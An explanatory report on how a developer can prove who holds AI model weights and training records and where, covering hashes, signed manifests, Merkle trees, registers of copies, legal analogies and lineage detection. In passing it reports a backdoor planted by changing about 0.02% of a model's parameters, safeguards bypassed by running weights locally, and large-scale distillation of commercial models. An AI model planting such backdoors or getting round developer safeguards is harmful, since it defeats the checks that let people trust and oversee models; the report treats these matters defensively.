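# Proving who holds AI model weights and training records, and where

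## What it means to hold model weights and training records

Custody of an AI model is the practical ability to read or use a copy of it. A model is a set of files, and the main ones contain its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who can read those numbers can run the model or change it. Developers usually also keep training records, which are the datasets, code, settings, logs and saved intermediate versions that show how they made the model.

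Proving custody means giving an outsider good reason to believe a claim about these files. The claim might be that a company has them, that they are stored in a certain country, that nobody else has a copy, or that an old copy no longer exists. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are far easier to support than others.

### Weights, checkpoints and training records

The size of a weight file is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) times the space each one takes. At 2 bytes each, a model with 1 trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Developers often compress the weights further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes only 1.56 TB, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That is about 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 16. One model can therefore exist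 as several quite different files, and a compressed copy is still usable.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints because large training runs are often interrupted. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected failures. The weights take 2 bytes per parameter, but resuming a run exactly where it stopped also requires data from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This data includes a more precise copy of the weights and two sets of running averages, which together add 12 bytes per parameter. The full checkpoint therefore takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion-parameter model. Because it contains the weights twice, a developer who lists the "model files" but not the "optimizer files" has left out a complete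 copy.

A checkpoint can also be split into many files stored in different places. Each of the thousands of chips in a training run saves its own piece, called a shard. Han and colleagues built a system that keeps frequent small updates in a machine's own memory and a neighbouring machine's, and sends full snapshots to remote storage.

Training records vary more. The Swiss project Apertus, led by two universities and a supercomputing centre, publishes nearly all of its records. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, intermediate checkpoints, data preparation pipelines, training code and evaluation software, plus an inventory of datasets with exact versions and licences. The project also releases a separate checkpoint for each main stage of the later training, so outsiders can follow how the model changed. The first Apertus models learned from 15 trillion tokens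 (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 60 TB, several hundred times the size of the larger model's weights. Most developers publish much less, so outsiders have to check their records without a public copy.

### What theft and loss cost

A model's weights are the product of everything that went into making it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense and needs little more than the computing power to run them. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can also bypass the developer's safeguards, which the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, speaking of models with published weights, called "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation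 and can lack oversight*. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that nobody can withdraw weights after deliberate publication, and the same is true after a leak.

A developer that loses its only copy of the weights has to train the model again. If it loses its training records instead, it may still have a working model but can no longer show what went into training it, which matters if someone claims their data was used.

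RAND grades a system's protection against theft by which attackers it can probably stop. Security Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, and Level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

In 2024 RAND considered Level 5 out of reach, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes Level 5 facilities that operators can build today with proven technology, at least for running finished models. A standard for the same level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), has been available since May. Level 3 is a nearer target for most companies. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls and allows six to twelve months to put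 them in place.

These security levels rate how hard it would be to steal the weights now. A company that reached Level 4 this spring may have had its weights stolen last autumn, so its level is weak evidence about who has a copy.

### Hashes, signatures, keys and commitments

Most technical evidence about files relies on the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same 32 bytes, and changing any part of the file changes them. Two people can therefore check that they have identical 2 TB files by comparing one line of text.

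A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, called the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. It does not show that the contents are true, or that the signer still has the file. A manifest is a list of files and their hashes that a developer has signed.

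An encryption key scrambles and unscrambles a file. An encrypted weight file is useless without the key, so custody of an encrypted copy means having both the file and the key.

A commitment is a fingerprint, or hash, that someone publishes now so that others can check the data later. A developer might publish the hash of its dataset list in January and show the list to an auditor in June. If the list's hash matches the published one, the developer has not altered the list since January. If the data is short or predictable, an outsider could hash likely guesses until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the data before hashing and reveal the number along with the data.

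If a whole file has a single hash, checking any part of the file means reading all of it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the hashes. In a toy version with four blocks, each block is a four-digit number, and the "hash" of a number is the remainder after dividing it by 97. Combining two hashes means writing them side by side and hashing the result.

```
top                      1969 → 29
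                       /           \
pairs         4093 → 19             3173 → 69
              /       \             /       \
blocks   1204 → 40  3391 → 93  5560 → 31  8027 → 73
```

Suppose a checker knows only the top value, 29, and wants to confirm the third block. The holder sends the block, 5560, and two hashes, 73 and 19. The checker works out 31 from the block, joins it with 73 to get 69, joins 19 with that to get 29, and has a match. Had the block been 5561, the top value would have come out as 32. (Division by 97 is no good in practice, since 5657 also leaves 31 and a cheat could swap it in. Real hash functions are designed to make such a swap infeasible.)

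The advantage of a hash tree grows with the size of the file. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models for customers on protected hardware, uses 4-kilobyte blocks. A 2 TB file has nearly 500 million such blocks, but checking one of them in a tree that joins hashes in pairs takes only 29 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

### Five claims in one sentence

Several kinds of people ask for proof of custody. Regulators need it when a safety or export rule depends on where a model is. Developers have invited some of this attention, and Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights* recommended regulation that encourages strong cybersecurity. A court that has ordered a party to preserve, hand over or destroy files will want to know whether it obeyed. Customers want to know whether a provider is running the exact model they chose or what Tinfoil calls a "silently quantized version",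 one that the provider has compressed without telling them. Cloud partners have the files on their own machines and need to know what they are answerable for. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure. Investors could lose money if a model leaks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic warned them in its October 2026 share filing that hackers, states or insiders could gain access to data about its models.

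A developer could answer all of them with "We hold the weights securely in country X." A listener may hear up to five claims in that statement.

1. Possession: the party has the file.
2. Identity: the file is the right one.
3. Location: the file is in the stated place.
4. Exclusivity: no copies exist beyond those the party has listed.
5. Deletion: a former copy is gone.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a company might have the correct file in Zurich and also a second copy in a forgotten backup in Singapore.

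The possession claim is false if the party cannot produce a readable copy on its own. For example, one shard of the checkpoint may be missing, or the file may be encrypted and somebody else may have the key. The party may even have nothing and fetch the data from another company whenever someone asks to see it.

The identity claim is false if the file differs from the one the party names, for example because it is an earlier, compressed or tampered version. Testing the model's behaviour cannot rule this out. In joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to check a cryptographic signature first, because "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is". The same article reports an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe in which changes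 to about 0.02% of a model's parameters planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour activated by a trigger. A hash comparison would detect such changes at once, provided the reference hash came from the real publisher. Saving the same numbers in another format also changes the hash, so a mismatch needs an explanation but does not prove tampering.

The location claim is false if the storage is somewhere else. It can also be true but misleading about custody, for example when the disk is in country X but engineers in country Y read the weights over a network, or when the only key to an encrypted copy is in Y.

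A single unlisted copy makes the exclusivity claim false, wherever it is and whoever has it. RAND counts extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to stealing weights, and notes that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. The exclusivity claim covers only files, so it can be true even if a rival has partly reproduced the model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and doesn't require a copy of the weight file. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

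A deletion claim is false if anything survives that someone could use to rebuild the copy, such as a backup, the optimizer's version of the weights, or an encrypted file whose key still exists. The claim covers only the copy it names, so a company can truthfully say "We deleted the copy on that server" while keeping another copy on a different server. A partner who promises at the end of a contract that it has nothing left is making an exclusivity claim about its own systems as well as a deletion claim.

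### Two meanings of "attestation"

Lawyers and accountants use "attestation" to mean a person's signed statement that something is true. Hardware engineers use it to mean a message that a chip signs with a built-in key to report what hardware and software is running. Someone who asks for one kind and receives the other can easily mistake what has been proved.

A person can make a statement about anything, including matters that no machine could measure, such as whether a former employee kept a copy. How far it can be trusted depends on what the signer knows and what consequences they would face if it were false. The chip's report is much harder to forge but covers much less. Tinfoil explains that the report normally records the state of a machine at launch, whereas the weights load from disk afterwards, so even a flawless report may not cover them. Tinfoil therefore puts the top hash of a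 Merkle tree into the launch settings, along with software that checks every block as the machine reads it. The report then covers the weights on that machine, but it would not reveal a second copy on an ordinary disk in another building.

From here on, a custody statement is a signed declaration by a person or company about who holds which copies, and where. Hardware attestation means a message from a chip, typically about a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out the machine's own operator. Auditors also use "attestation" for some of their work on other people's statements. That work produces an assurance report, which is an independent auditor's written conclusion about someone else's statement or controls.

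## How holding a file differs from holding a paper record

People usually get their idea of what it means to hold a record from paper. Holding an original deed or promissory note is good evidence because there is only one original, it is in one place, someone who hands it over no longer has it, and paper and ink tend to show tampering.

A bill of lading, the document a shipping company issues for a cargo, depends on all four. Its holder can claim the goods from the carrier, so a trader can sell a cargo still at sea by handing over the bill. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* describe it as a document that "embodies" the carrier's obligation instead of merely recording it. The seller can't keep the original after handing it over, so the buyer doesn't need to search the seller's office for it. However, the United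 Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2021) called paper "far from perfect" in a presentation on trade documents and noted that fraud was rising.

### What a file lacks and what engineers can restore

Protection against tampering is the easiest property to restore. Comparing a file's hash with a trusted one reveals even a single changed bit, whereas any examination of paper can miss a small change. Paper's one advantage here is that it ages, so an examiner can sometimes tell which of two sheets is older. Two identical files offer no such evidence, and the dates a computer shows next to them are ordinary data that the owner can edit. A developer can partly make up for this by publishing a commitment, which shows that the file existed by a certain day, but not who made it or how many copies there were.

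Location is harder to prove for a file than for a paper record. Each copy is on a physical device and so has a location, but a model with 40 copies may be in 40 places. Copies can also move quickly, since a 2 TB weight file crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. Finding weights on a drive in Zurich, unlike finding a deed in a safe, therefore shows an inspector only where one copy is at that moment. Technical tests can support a claim that a party has a particular file, or has it in a particular region, but they too concern one copy at a time.

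Sending a file creates another copy, so the sender still has the original. Even a command to "move" a file to another machine copies it first and then deletes the old version. The recipient sees the new copy arrive but has to take the deletion on trust. Engineers can make a transfer deprive the giver of an item if the item is an entry in a shared ledger. Once the ledger lists Bob as the entry's owner instead of Alice, the software rejects any further instructions from Alice, whatever is on her disk. Engineers can't do this for a readable file whose use doesn't depend on the ledger.

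They also can't ensure that a readable file is the only copy. No test can tell which of several identical copies the developer saved first. The developer may call one copy the master, but the other 39 run the same model. Examining a copy can show whether it is intact and perhaps where it is, but not whether someone has made another, so nobody can prove an exclusivity claim from the files alone.

### Having the file without being able to use it

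Someone can have an encrypted file without being able to use it. A cloud company that stores an encrypted weight file but lacks the key does not have custody of the model, while an engineer who has the key and can download the file does, even if the company owns every drive the file is stored on.

The difficulty then moves to the key, which is also just data and, at a typical length of 32 bytes, is much quicker to copy. But because the key is small, a developer can keep it inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and doesn't release them. If a key has only ever existed inside one such device, the device has much in common with a paper original: there is one, it is in one room, and whoever gives it away can no longer decrypt the file. (In practice most operators would want a backup, since losing the only key means losing every copy that depends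 on it.)

A developer can also divide a key among several people so that, for example, at least three of five must cooperate to decrypt the weights. If three of them reassemble the key on an ordinary computer, though, someone could copy the whole key from that computer.

Encryption also stops protecting the weights when the model runs, because the machine ordinarily has to decrypt them into memory. Someone who can read that memory can save an unencrypted copy. That copy works without the key, as does any copy made before the developer encrypted the file. A well-guarded key is therefore good evidence about who can use the encrypted copies, but it is not evidence about unencrypted ones.

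### The database that nobody could possess

In *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (March 2014), the English Court of Appeal had to decide whether a person can possess data. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to maintain its subscriber database. After a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the database until it paid. Your Response claimed a possessory lien, which is the right of someone who has worked on another person's property to keep it until the owner pays. Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* gives dry cleaners and car mechanics as the classic examples.

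The court held that a lien can't be exercised over a database, because a lien requires possession and the common law recognises possession only of tangible things. Practical control of data doesn't count as possession. The company Your Response also had trouble showing that its control was exclusive, because sharing a password was inconsistent with that, according to Gowling WLG's *I want my data back*. Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens* reports that the judges accepted there was a powerful case for changing the law but left the change to Parliament. Pinsent Masons quoted Lord Justice Moore-Bick's finding that Your Response had broken its contract by refusing to supply a copy of the data.

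A cloud company that stores weights for a developer with unpaid bills would probably face the same obstacle in England. Its contract might let it suspend the service, but it couldn't rely on the right a mechanic has to keep a car until the owner pays for the repair. That right would often give the company little leverage anyway, because a developer can use other copies of its weights, while a car's owner usually has no duplicate.

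The ruling also matters to anyone drafting a contract or an order about weights. A promise to "return possession" of a model is vague in a legal system that doesn't recognise possession of data for general purposes. It is much clearer to promise to supply a readable copy, hand over the keys and stop using every other copy, although it is hard to check that the other copies are no longer used.

### Exclusive control instead of possession

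International trade needed electronic originals more urgently. Ocean carriers issued about 16 million original bills of lading in 2020, more than 99% of them on paper, according to an industry estimate cited by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Carriers used paper partly because UK law didn't recognise possession of an electronic document.

UNCITRAL (2017) had already proposed replacing possession with control in its Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records, a template for countries to adopt. Under the model law, an electronic record can take the place of a paper one if a reliable method identifies it as the authoritative record, keeps it intact, gives one person exclusive control of it and identifies that person.

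The UK Parliament's *Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023* takes a similar approach, and says outright that a person may possess an electronic trade document. The document qualifies if a reliable system does five things:

1. It distinguishes the document from any copies.
2. It protects the document against unauthorised changes.
3. It prevents more than one person from exercising control at once.
4. It lets anyone who can exercise control demonstrate that they can.
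5. It ensures that a transfer deprives the previous controller of control.

These requirements reproduce three properties of paper records but omit location. UNCITRAL even provides that having equipment in a place doesn't by itself make it a company's place of business. These laws are therefore not much help in determining which country a model is in.

They also allow any number of copies to exist. Several people may know the private key to a document, as long as the system lets only one of them use it at a time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that someone who keeps a copy after a transfer has not kept control, and that reading a document alone does not count as using it. Its example is a firm that unloads ships and needs to check a bill of lading on screen. Reading the bill does not entitle the firm to the cargo, which the carrier will deliver only to the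 person in control.

Both rules give the wrong answer for weights. Anyone who can read a weight file can copy it, and anyone who keeps a copy can go on running the model. A bill of lading is valuable because a carrier has promised to deliver goods, so the law can make a copy worthless by releasing the carrier from any duty to honour it. The law can't make copied weights worthless in this way, because their value is in the numbers themselves and a computer can use those numbers from any copy.

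When someone converts a paper bill into an electronic one under the UK Act, the paper version ceases to have effect, even if the sheet is still in a drawer. A legislature could ban the use of an old weight file, and a court could punish someone who used it anyway, but the file would still work. The Act does not cover weights, because it applies only to trade documents that a person must possess to claim what someone else owes them.

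The Act's tests of a reliable system would transfer more easily. A court may consider the system's operating rules, its protection against unauthorised access, the security of its hardware and software, and how often an independent body audits it. A regulator could reasonably ask the same about a system that stores weights. UNCITRAL also accepts a method that has worked in practice, whatever its design. This is harder to show for weights because a person with a secret copy of a model has no reason to come forward, whereas two people who claim the same cargo will soon discover each other.

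### A registry for mortgage notes

The United States has applied the idea of a single authoritative copy to home loans. Borrowers sign a promissory note, a promise to repay, which lenders often sell to investors. A federal law of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, allows the note to be electronic if the borrower agrees. One way to meet the law's requirements is to keep a single authoritative copy that is unique and identifiable, and to make every other copy readily recognisable as not the authoritative one.

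Most participants rely on a registry that has run since 2004. According to ICE's *MERS® eRegistry*, the registry names two parties for each note. The controller has the same legal position as the holder of a paper note, and the "location" stores the authoritative copy. MERS's undated *eRegistry Brochure* reports over two million registered notes.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies that buy mortgages under federal oversight, require lenders to register each electronic note within one business day. The registry receives the note, checks its hash and some key details, then deletes the note but keeps the hash. When the lender sells the loan, it sends the file to the buyer and asks the registry to transfer control. The buyer's system compares the file's hash with the one in the registry and accepts the note if they match. Control and location can also change separately. For example,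 Freddie Mac may transfer control to the company that collects the payments while keeping the file in its own storage.

A registry entry does not settle every dispute. Borrowers can demand reasonable proof that the person enforcing a note controls it. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *eMortgage Foreclosure Educational Aid* (2023) lists four court decisions about electronic notes. Lenders established their right to foreclose in two of them and failed to in the other two. The guide also includes a sample affidavit for such cases, in which an employee swears to the facts under penalty of perjury and attaches the registry's transaction history.

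The developer with 40 copies of a 2 TB model could use a similar registry to record a controller and a storage company for each copy. The registry would need only the hashes, so nobody could steal the weights from it. Outsiders could see who had accepted responsibility for each copy and when that changed, which would be useful evidence. Recording the controller separately from the location suits weights well because a cloud company often stores files that someone else controls.

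An extra copy of a mortgage note is harmless because the borrower owes the money only once, to the controller. But if the developer named one copy of its weights as authoritative, the other 39 would work just as well, and so would an unregistered stolen copy. The mortgage registry also blocks duplicate registrations, but a compressed copy of a model has a different hash and could pass as a new file.

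A registry for weights would be more effective if unregistered copies could be blocked from running. Chips that decrypted only registered files could do this for encrypted weights, but anyone who already had an unencrypted copy could run it on other chips.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Copyright law raises a different question about whether a person can possess a model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Part of the case concerned the finished weights, which people in the UK could download. Under UK law, a person may not import an "article" that is an infringing copy of a work, or possess one in the course of business, if they know or have reason to believe that it infringes.

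Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's argument that an article has to be a physical object. The copyright statute treats electronic storage in any medium as copying, so she concluded that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an infringing copy and therefore an article. *Your Response* did not prevent this conclusion, because it concerned possession at common law, not under this statute. English law can therefore recognise possession of an electronic copy for some purposes and not others.

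Cloud files are stored on physical devices in data centres, so the judge was wrong as a matter of engineering to describe cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation". That description is unsuitable for people who need to know where weights are. The error makes little difference to the copyright conclusion, because the statute covers storage in any medium.

Getty lost this part of the case anyway, because the judge held that an article can be an infringing copy only if it has contained a copy of the work at some point. An earlier case had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy, but only while it contained copied data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's pictures, and Getty did not argue that they had. One expert pointed out that a dataset used in training took up about 220 TB, while the weights took up 3.44 GB. But the experts agreed that such models can memorise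 individual images, so a claimant with evidence of memorisation might have a stronger case. The ruling also leaves open whether copying a weight file infringes any right in the weights themselves.

Getty had earlier dropped its claim about copying during training because it had no evidence that the copying happened in the UK. Stability had stored copies of the images on Amazon's cloud service and loaded them temporarily into the memory of the chips that trained the model. UK copyright law covers acts in the UK, and those machines were elsewhere. Some of Stability's staff and contractors were in the UK, so Getty had thought the claim worth pursuing. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty struggled to work out what had happened where, partly because Stability had kept limited records. Stability's witnesses then testified that all the training had run on servers outside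 the UK. The case shows why a developer may need training records that identify machines and their locations as well as datasets.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reported that she considered the issue a "pure question of law", and Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, quoted her view that it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. A key question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court's interpretation stands unless the appeal judges overturn it.

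### How archivists judge authenticity

Archivists often have to vouch for records long after the people who made them have died. They examine the document itself, but they also rely heavily on its history: who created it, who has kept it since, and whether each keeper passed it directly to the next. If responsible people have kept it without a break, nobody else had much opportunity to alter or replace it. A letter from a ministry's own files therefore deserves more trust than a similar letter that turns up at a market with no history. Police and courts use a chain of custody for physical evidence for much the same reason.

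Chain of custody works for files because it doesn't require the record to be unique. The mortgage registry already uses a version of it, with an electronic audit trail in place of the chain of signatures on a paper note. A developer could do the same for a training dataset by recording the date, hash, sender and recipient of every transfer, with both parties signing each entry. If the hashes match from one entry to the next, the data has not changed, and the signatures show who was responsible for it in between. Someone other than the developer should also hold the log, because a developer with the only copy could rewrite the entries and sign them again.

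If an unbroken chain of custody shows that a paper letter was in a ministry's files from 1920 to 2020, it also shows that nobody else had the letter during that time. A custody log for a weight file can't rule out other holders, because any of the file's keepers could have made a copy and passed on the file with its hash unchanged.

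## Listing every copy

A developer can't prove from its files that nobody else has a copy, but it can list every copy it knows about. Other people can then check this list, or register. An inspector can visit a listed location, a partner can confirm its own entry, and anyone who finds an unlisted copy has shown that the register is incomplete. Even a careful company may struggle to compile a register. In 2024 RAND warned that researchers may copy weights to a separate server to work with them, leaving untracked copies on the internal network.

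### What counts as a copy

A file belongs in the register if someone could run the model from it, or rebuild a working model by adding only things they could easily get. That includes:

- the final weights, in every format and level of compression
- checkpoints, including the copy inside the optimizer files
- fine-tuned versions, which someone has trained further for a particular task
- backups, including the snapshots that storage systems take automatically
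- caches on inference machines (the ones that run the finished model), which keep the weights on a local disk so that they can restart quickly
- copies in partners' clouds and at customers' sites
- removable drives and tapes, including those waiting for disposal.

Encrypted copies count too, since a key may turn up later.

Some files are harder to classify. Checkpoints range from nearly worthless in the first hour of training to almost the finished model in the last. A developer might list late checkpoints one by one and early ones by folder, but it should state the cut-off, or readers will assume there isn't one. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file containing only the changes to the original weights. It is useless alone, but an engineer can merge it with the original weights to make another complete model. If a checkpoint is split into shards, the whole set is one copy with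 several locations.

Cloud storage services commonly duplicate each file across several disks or buildings, so what an engineer sees as one file may be stored as three copies. A single entry in the list can cover them all if the cloud company states where it keeps the duplicates. Every machine running the model also holds a copy in memory. These copies appear and disappear from minute to minute, so it is more practical to list the machines that are allowed to decrypt the weights than to list each copy.

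### What to record about each copy

Take an invented developer whose model has 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 2 TB. It has 3,000 storage locations (servers, disk arrays, tapes and cloud storage areas that could hold a file of that size) and has listed 40 copies. Four of its entries might look like this:

| Copy | Place | Legal holder | Key holder | Purpose | Date made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
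| 1 | Developer's data centre, Zurich | Developer | Developer's security team | Main stored copy | 3 February |
| 14 | Cloud company's data centre, Frankfurt | Cloud company | Developer's security team | Serving European customers | 20 February |
| 36 | Tape vault near Dublin | Storage contractor | Two of the developer's directors, jointly | Recovery after a disaster | 1 March |
| 39 | Customer's server room, Oslo | Customer | Customer | Running the model on site | 12 May |

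The legal holder is the company responsible for the copy, usually under a contract. It may not have a key, as with the cloud company in Frankfurt. The customer in Oslo has a key and could make further copies without the developer's knowledge, so copy 39 deserves the most attention. The purpose column helps the developer notice copies it no longer needs, such as one for a customer whose contract has ended.

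Each entry also needs a hash, and an encrypted copy needs two, one of the encrypted file and one of the unencrypted weights. If the developer encrypts the same weights with 40 different keys, it gets 40 files with 40 different hashes. The cloud company can use the hash of the encrypted file to confirm that its copy is intact without being able to read it. Only someone with the key can use the hash of the weights to check that the copy is the right model.

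A full register would be useful to a thief, so the developer may want to show each customer only the entry that concerns it. The developer can build a Merkle tree from the 40 entries, with a random number added to each, and publish the top hash. Each customer then needs at most six hashes to confirm that its entry is in the register, and learns nothing about the other 39.

### Putting the register together

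Copies appear and disappear all day, so a register describes a particular moment. The developer could compile it as follows:

1. Choose the date and time that the register will describe.
2. List the storage locations before looking for files. Cloud bills, purchase records, backup schedules and contracts should reveal places that the engineers have forgotten.
3. Look for weights in each location, and ask partners and customers to do the same and sign their own entries.
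4. Hash every copy.
5. Find out who can use each key, including anyone with a backup of it.
6. Put a named employee in charge of each entry. If nobody can explain why a copy exists, either delete it or find it an owner.
7. Sign the register, with its date, and publish its hash.

A machine that reads and hashes 2 gigabytes per second needs about 17 minutes for one copy. Hashing all 40 copies, or 80 TB, would take 11 hours one after another, and much less if each site hashes its own. Getting reliable answers from partners is likely to take longer than the hashing, and the developer can seldom check those answers itself.

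The register will soon be out of date unless people have to update it whenever they make a copy. The system that hands out keys can enforce this by refusing any copy without an entry. When someone deletes a copy, the developer should keep its entry and add the date, the method and the name of the person who did it. Otherwise, an outsider can't tell a deleted copy from one that someone quietly removed from the register.

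Training records can go in the same register, with the same columns. Each model's entry should point to the datasets, code version, settings and logs from its training run. Some records will be held elsewhere. If a licensed dataset stays with its seller, for example, the seller is the legal holder. The developer should also record which machines it used for each stage of training and where they were. Getty Images struggled to establish these details about Stability AI's training.

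A register can't cover everything that went into making a model. RAND notes that developers can centralise weights, but the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The register should therefore list only files and shouldn't claim to cover every trace of the training.

### Signing a manifest

The register shows where the copies are, and a manifest shows what each one should contain. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how signing software of this kind works:

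1. The software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. It writes the name and hash of each file in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the whole manifest with its private key.
4. The software saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, along with the public key or certificate needed to check them. The model's own files don't change.
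5. The recipient's software hashes the files it received, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature and who made it.

In Red Hat's demonstration with a small IBM model, deleting one settings file makes the check fail even though the weights are intact. Signing each file separately would not catch the deletion, and would also let someone combine validly signed files from different versions. The single signature is particularly useful for a checkpoint split into thousands of shards, because the check fails if even one shard is missing.

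Developers can sign with their own key or use Sigstore, a service that issues a certificate tied to the signer's online identity and records the signature in a public log. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the log helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. Developers who don't want a public record of when they signed a secret model can use the format with private logs or ordinary company keys. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the format for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

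A signed manifest is therefore good evidence of identity and integrity, but not of custody. A thief who copies the whole folder gets the same "Verification succeeded" message as the developer, and the manifest would remain valid even if the developer deleted all 40 copies.

An ordinary manifest has only one hash for each file. To allow checks of single blocks, the developer can add the top hash of a Merkle tree for the weights. With 2 TB of weights in blocks of 4,096 bytes, the numbers are:

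- 2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 = 488,281,250 blocks
- 2²⁸ is about 268 million, which is too few, and 2²⁹ is about 537 million, so the tree needs 29 levels
- 29 hashes × 32 bytes = 928 bytes of proof for each block.

The proofs are tiny, but the hashes of the blocks fill 15.6 GB, and the whole tree takes about twice that. Blocks of 1 million bytes would reduce the tree to about 128 MB and the proof to 672 bytes, but each check would require reading a million bytes instead of about four thousand. One tree is enough for all 40 copies because they contain the same weights.

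### Finding compressed and altered copies

Suppose an engineer compresses the weights to 4 bits each so that the model can run on cheaper machines. The new file is about 0.5 TB and, like any altered or reformatted version, has a different hash. A search of the company's storage for the hashes in the register will therefore miss it.

The simplest remedy is to make a manifest for every new version and record the hash of the version it came from. In a draft internet standard, Sharif proposes signing compressed weights as well as the full-precision ones. This remedy relies on the engineer following the rules, so it won't reveal a version someone made informally.

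A developer can also compare the weights themselves, because compression and fine-tuning usually leave most of the original pattern in place. Imagine a model with only four weights, and compression that rounds each to the nearest 0.125:

| Model | Weights | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.137, −0.842, 0.455, 0.021 | 1 |
| Compressed | 0.125, −0.875, 0.500, 0.000 | 0.999 |
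| Unrelated | 0.500, 0.250, 0.300, −0.600 | −0.02 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers follow the same pattern. Calculating it means multiplying the lists pair by pair, adding up the results, and dividing by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squares). For the compressed model this is 0.9814 ÷ (0.9671 × 1.0155), or 0.999. Two unrelated lists of four numbers could look similar by chance, but this is very unlikely with millions of weights.

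Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a free tool that uses this comparison and four others. The toolkit starts with the models' settings files, and treats two models with identical designs as related. If the settings don't give a clear answer, it compares the weights directly and also compares how each model represents different tokens in relation to one another. Those relationships depend on the particular training run and survive fine-tuning. The toolkit combines the results into a score between 0 and 1.

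Cisco tested the toolkit on 111 pairs of models, about half of them related. It classified 107 pairs correctly and missed about one in 20 of the related pairs. It identified every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed version. The errors involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 narrower layers, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary before training it further. The vocabulary error matters more for a register because that model began as a copy of the original's weights, while the distilled model did not.

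A developer that trains several models with the same design should not rely on comparing settings, since this could label two separate training runs as related. The toolkit comes with fingerprints of only about 150 base models, so the developer would have to compare suspicious files with its own weights. It must first find those files and be able to read them. If an engineer compresses and then encrypts the model, the comparison won't work without the key.

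### What security standards ask for

Keeping a register is much easier if there are few copies in few places. RAND's 2024 report recommended moving all copies to a limited number of monitored systems with restricted access, because many other protections depend on it. The report's Level 2 still allows untracked copies on the internal network, as long as they meet the same security rules as the rest. A company must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly, so it could reach Level 2 without knowing how many copies it has. Level 3 allows the weights only in a small number of centrally managed locations, and researchers can't simply make another copy.

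In a later guide, RAND asks for a central inventory of production models. A company could satisfy this by listing only the models it offers to customers, leaving out checkpoints and research copies, which may be just as valuable to a thief. The guide also recommends regular backups, and each backup is another copy to list.

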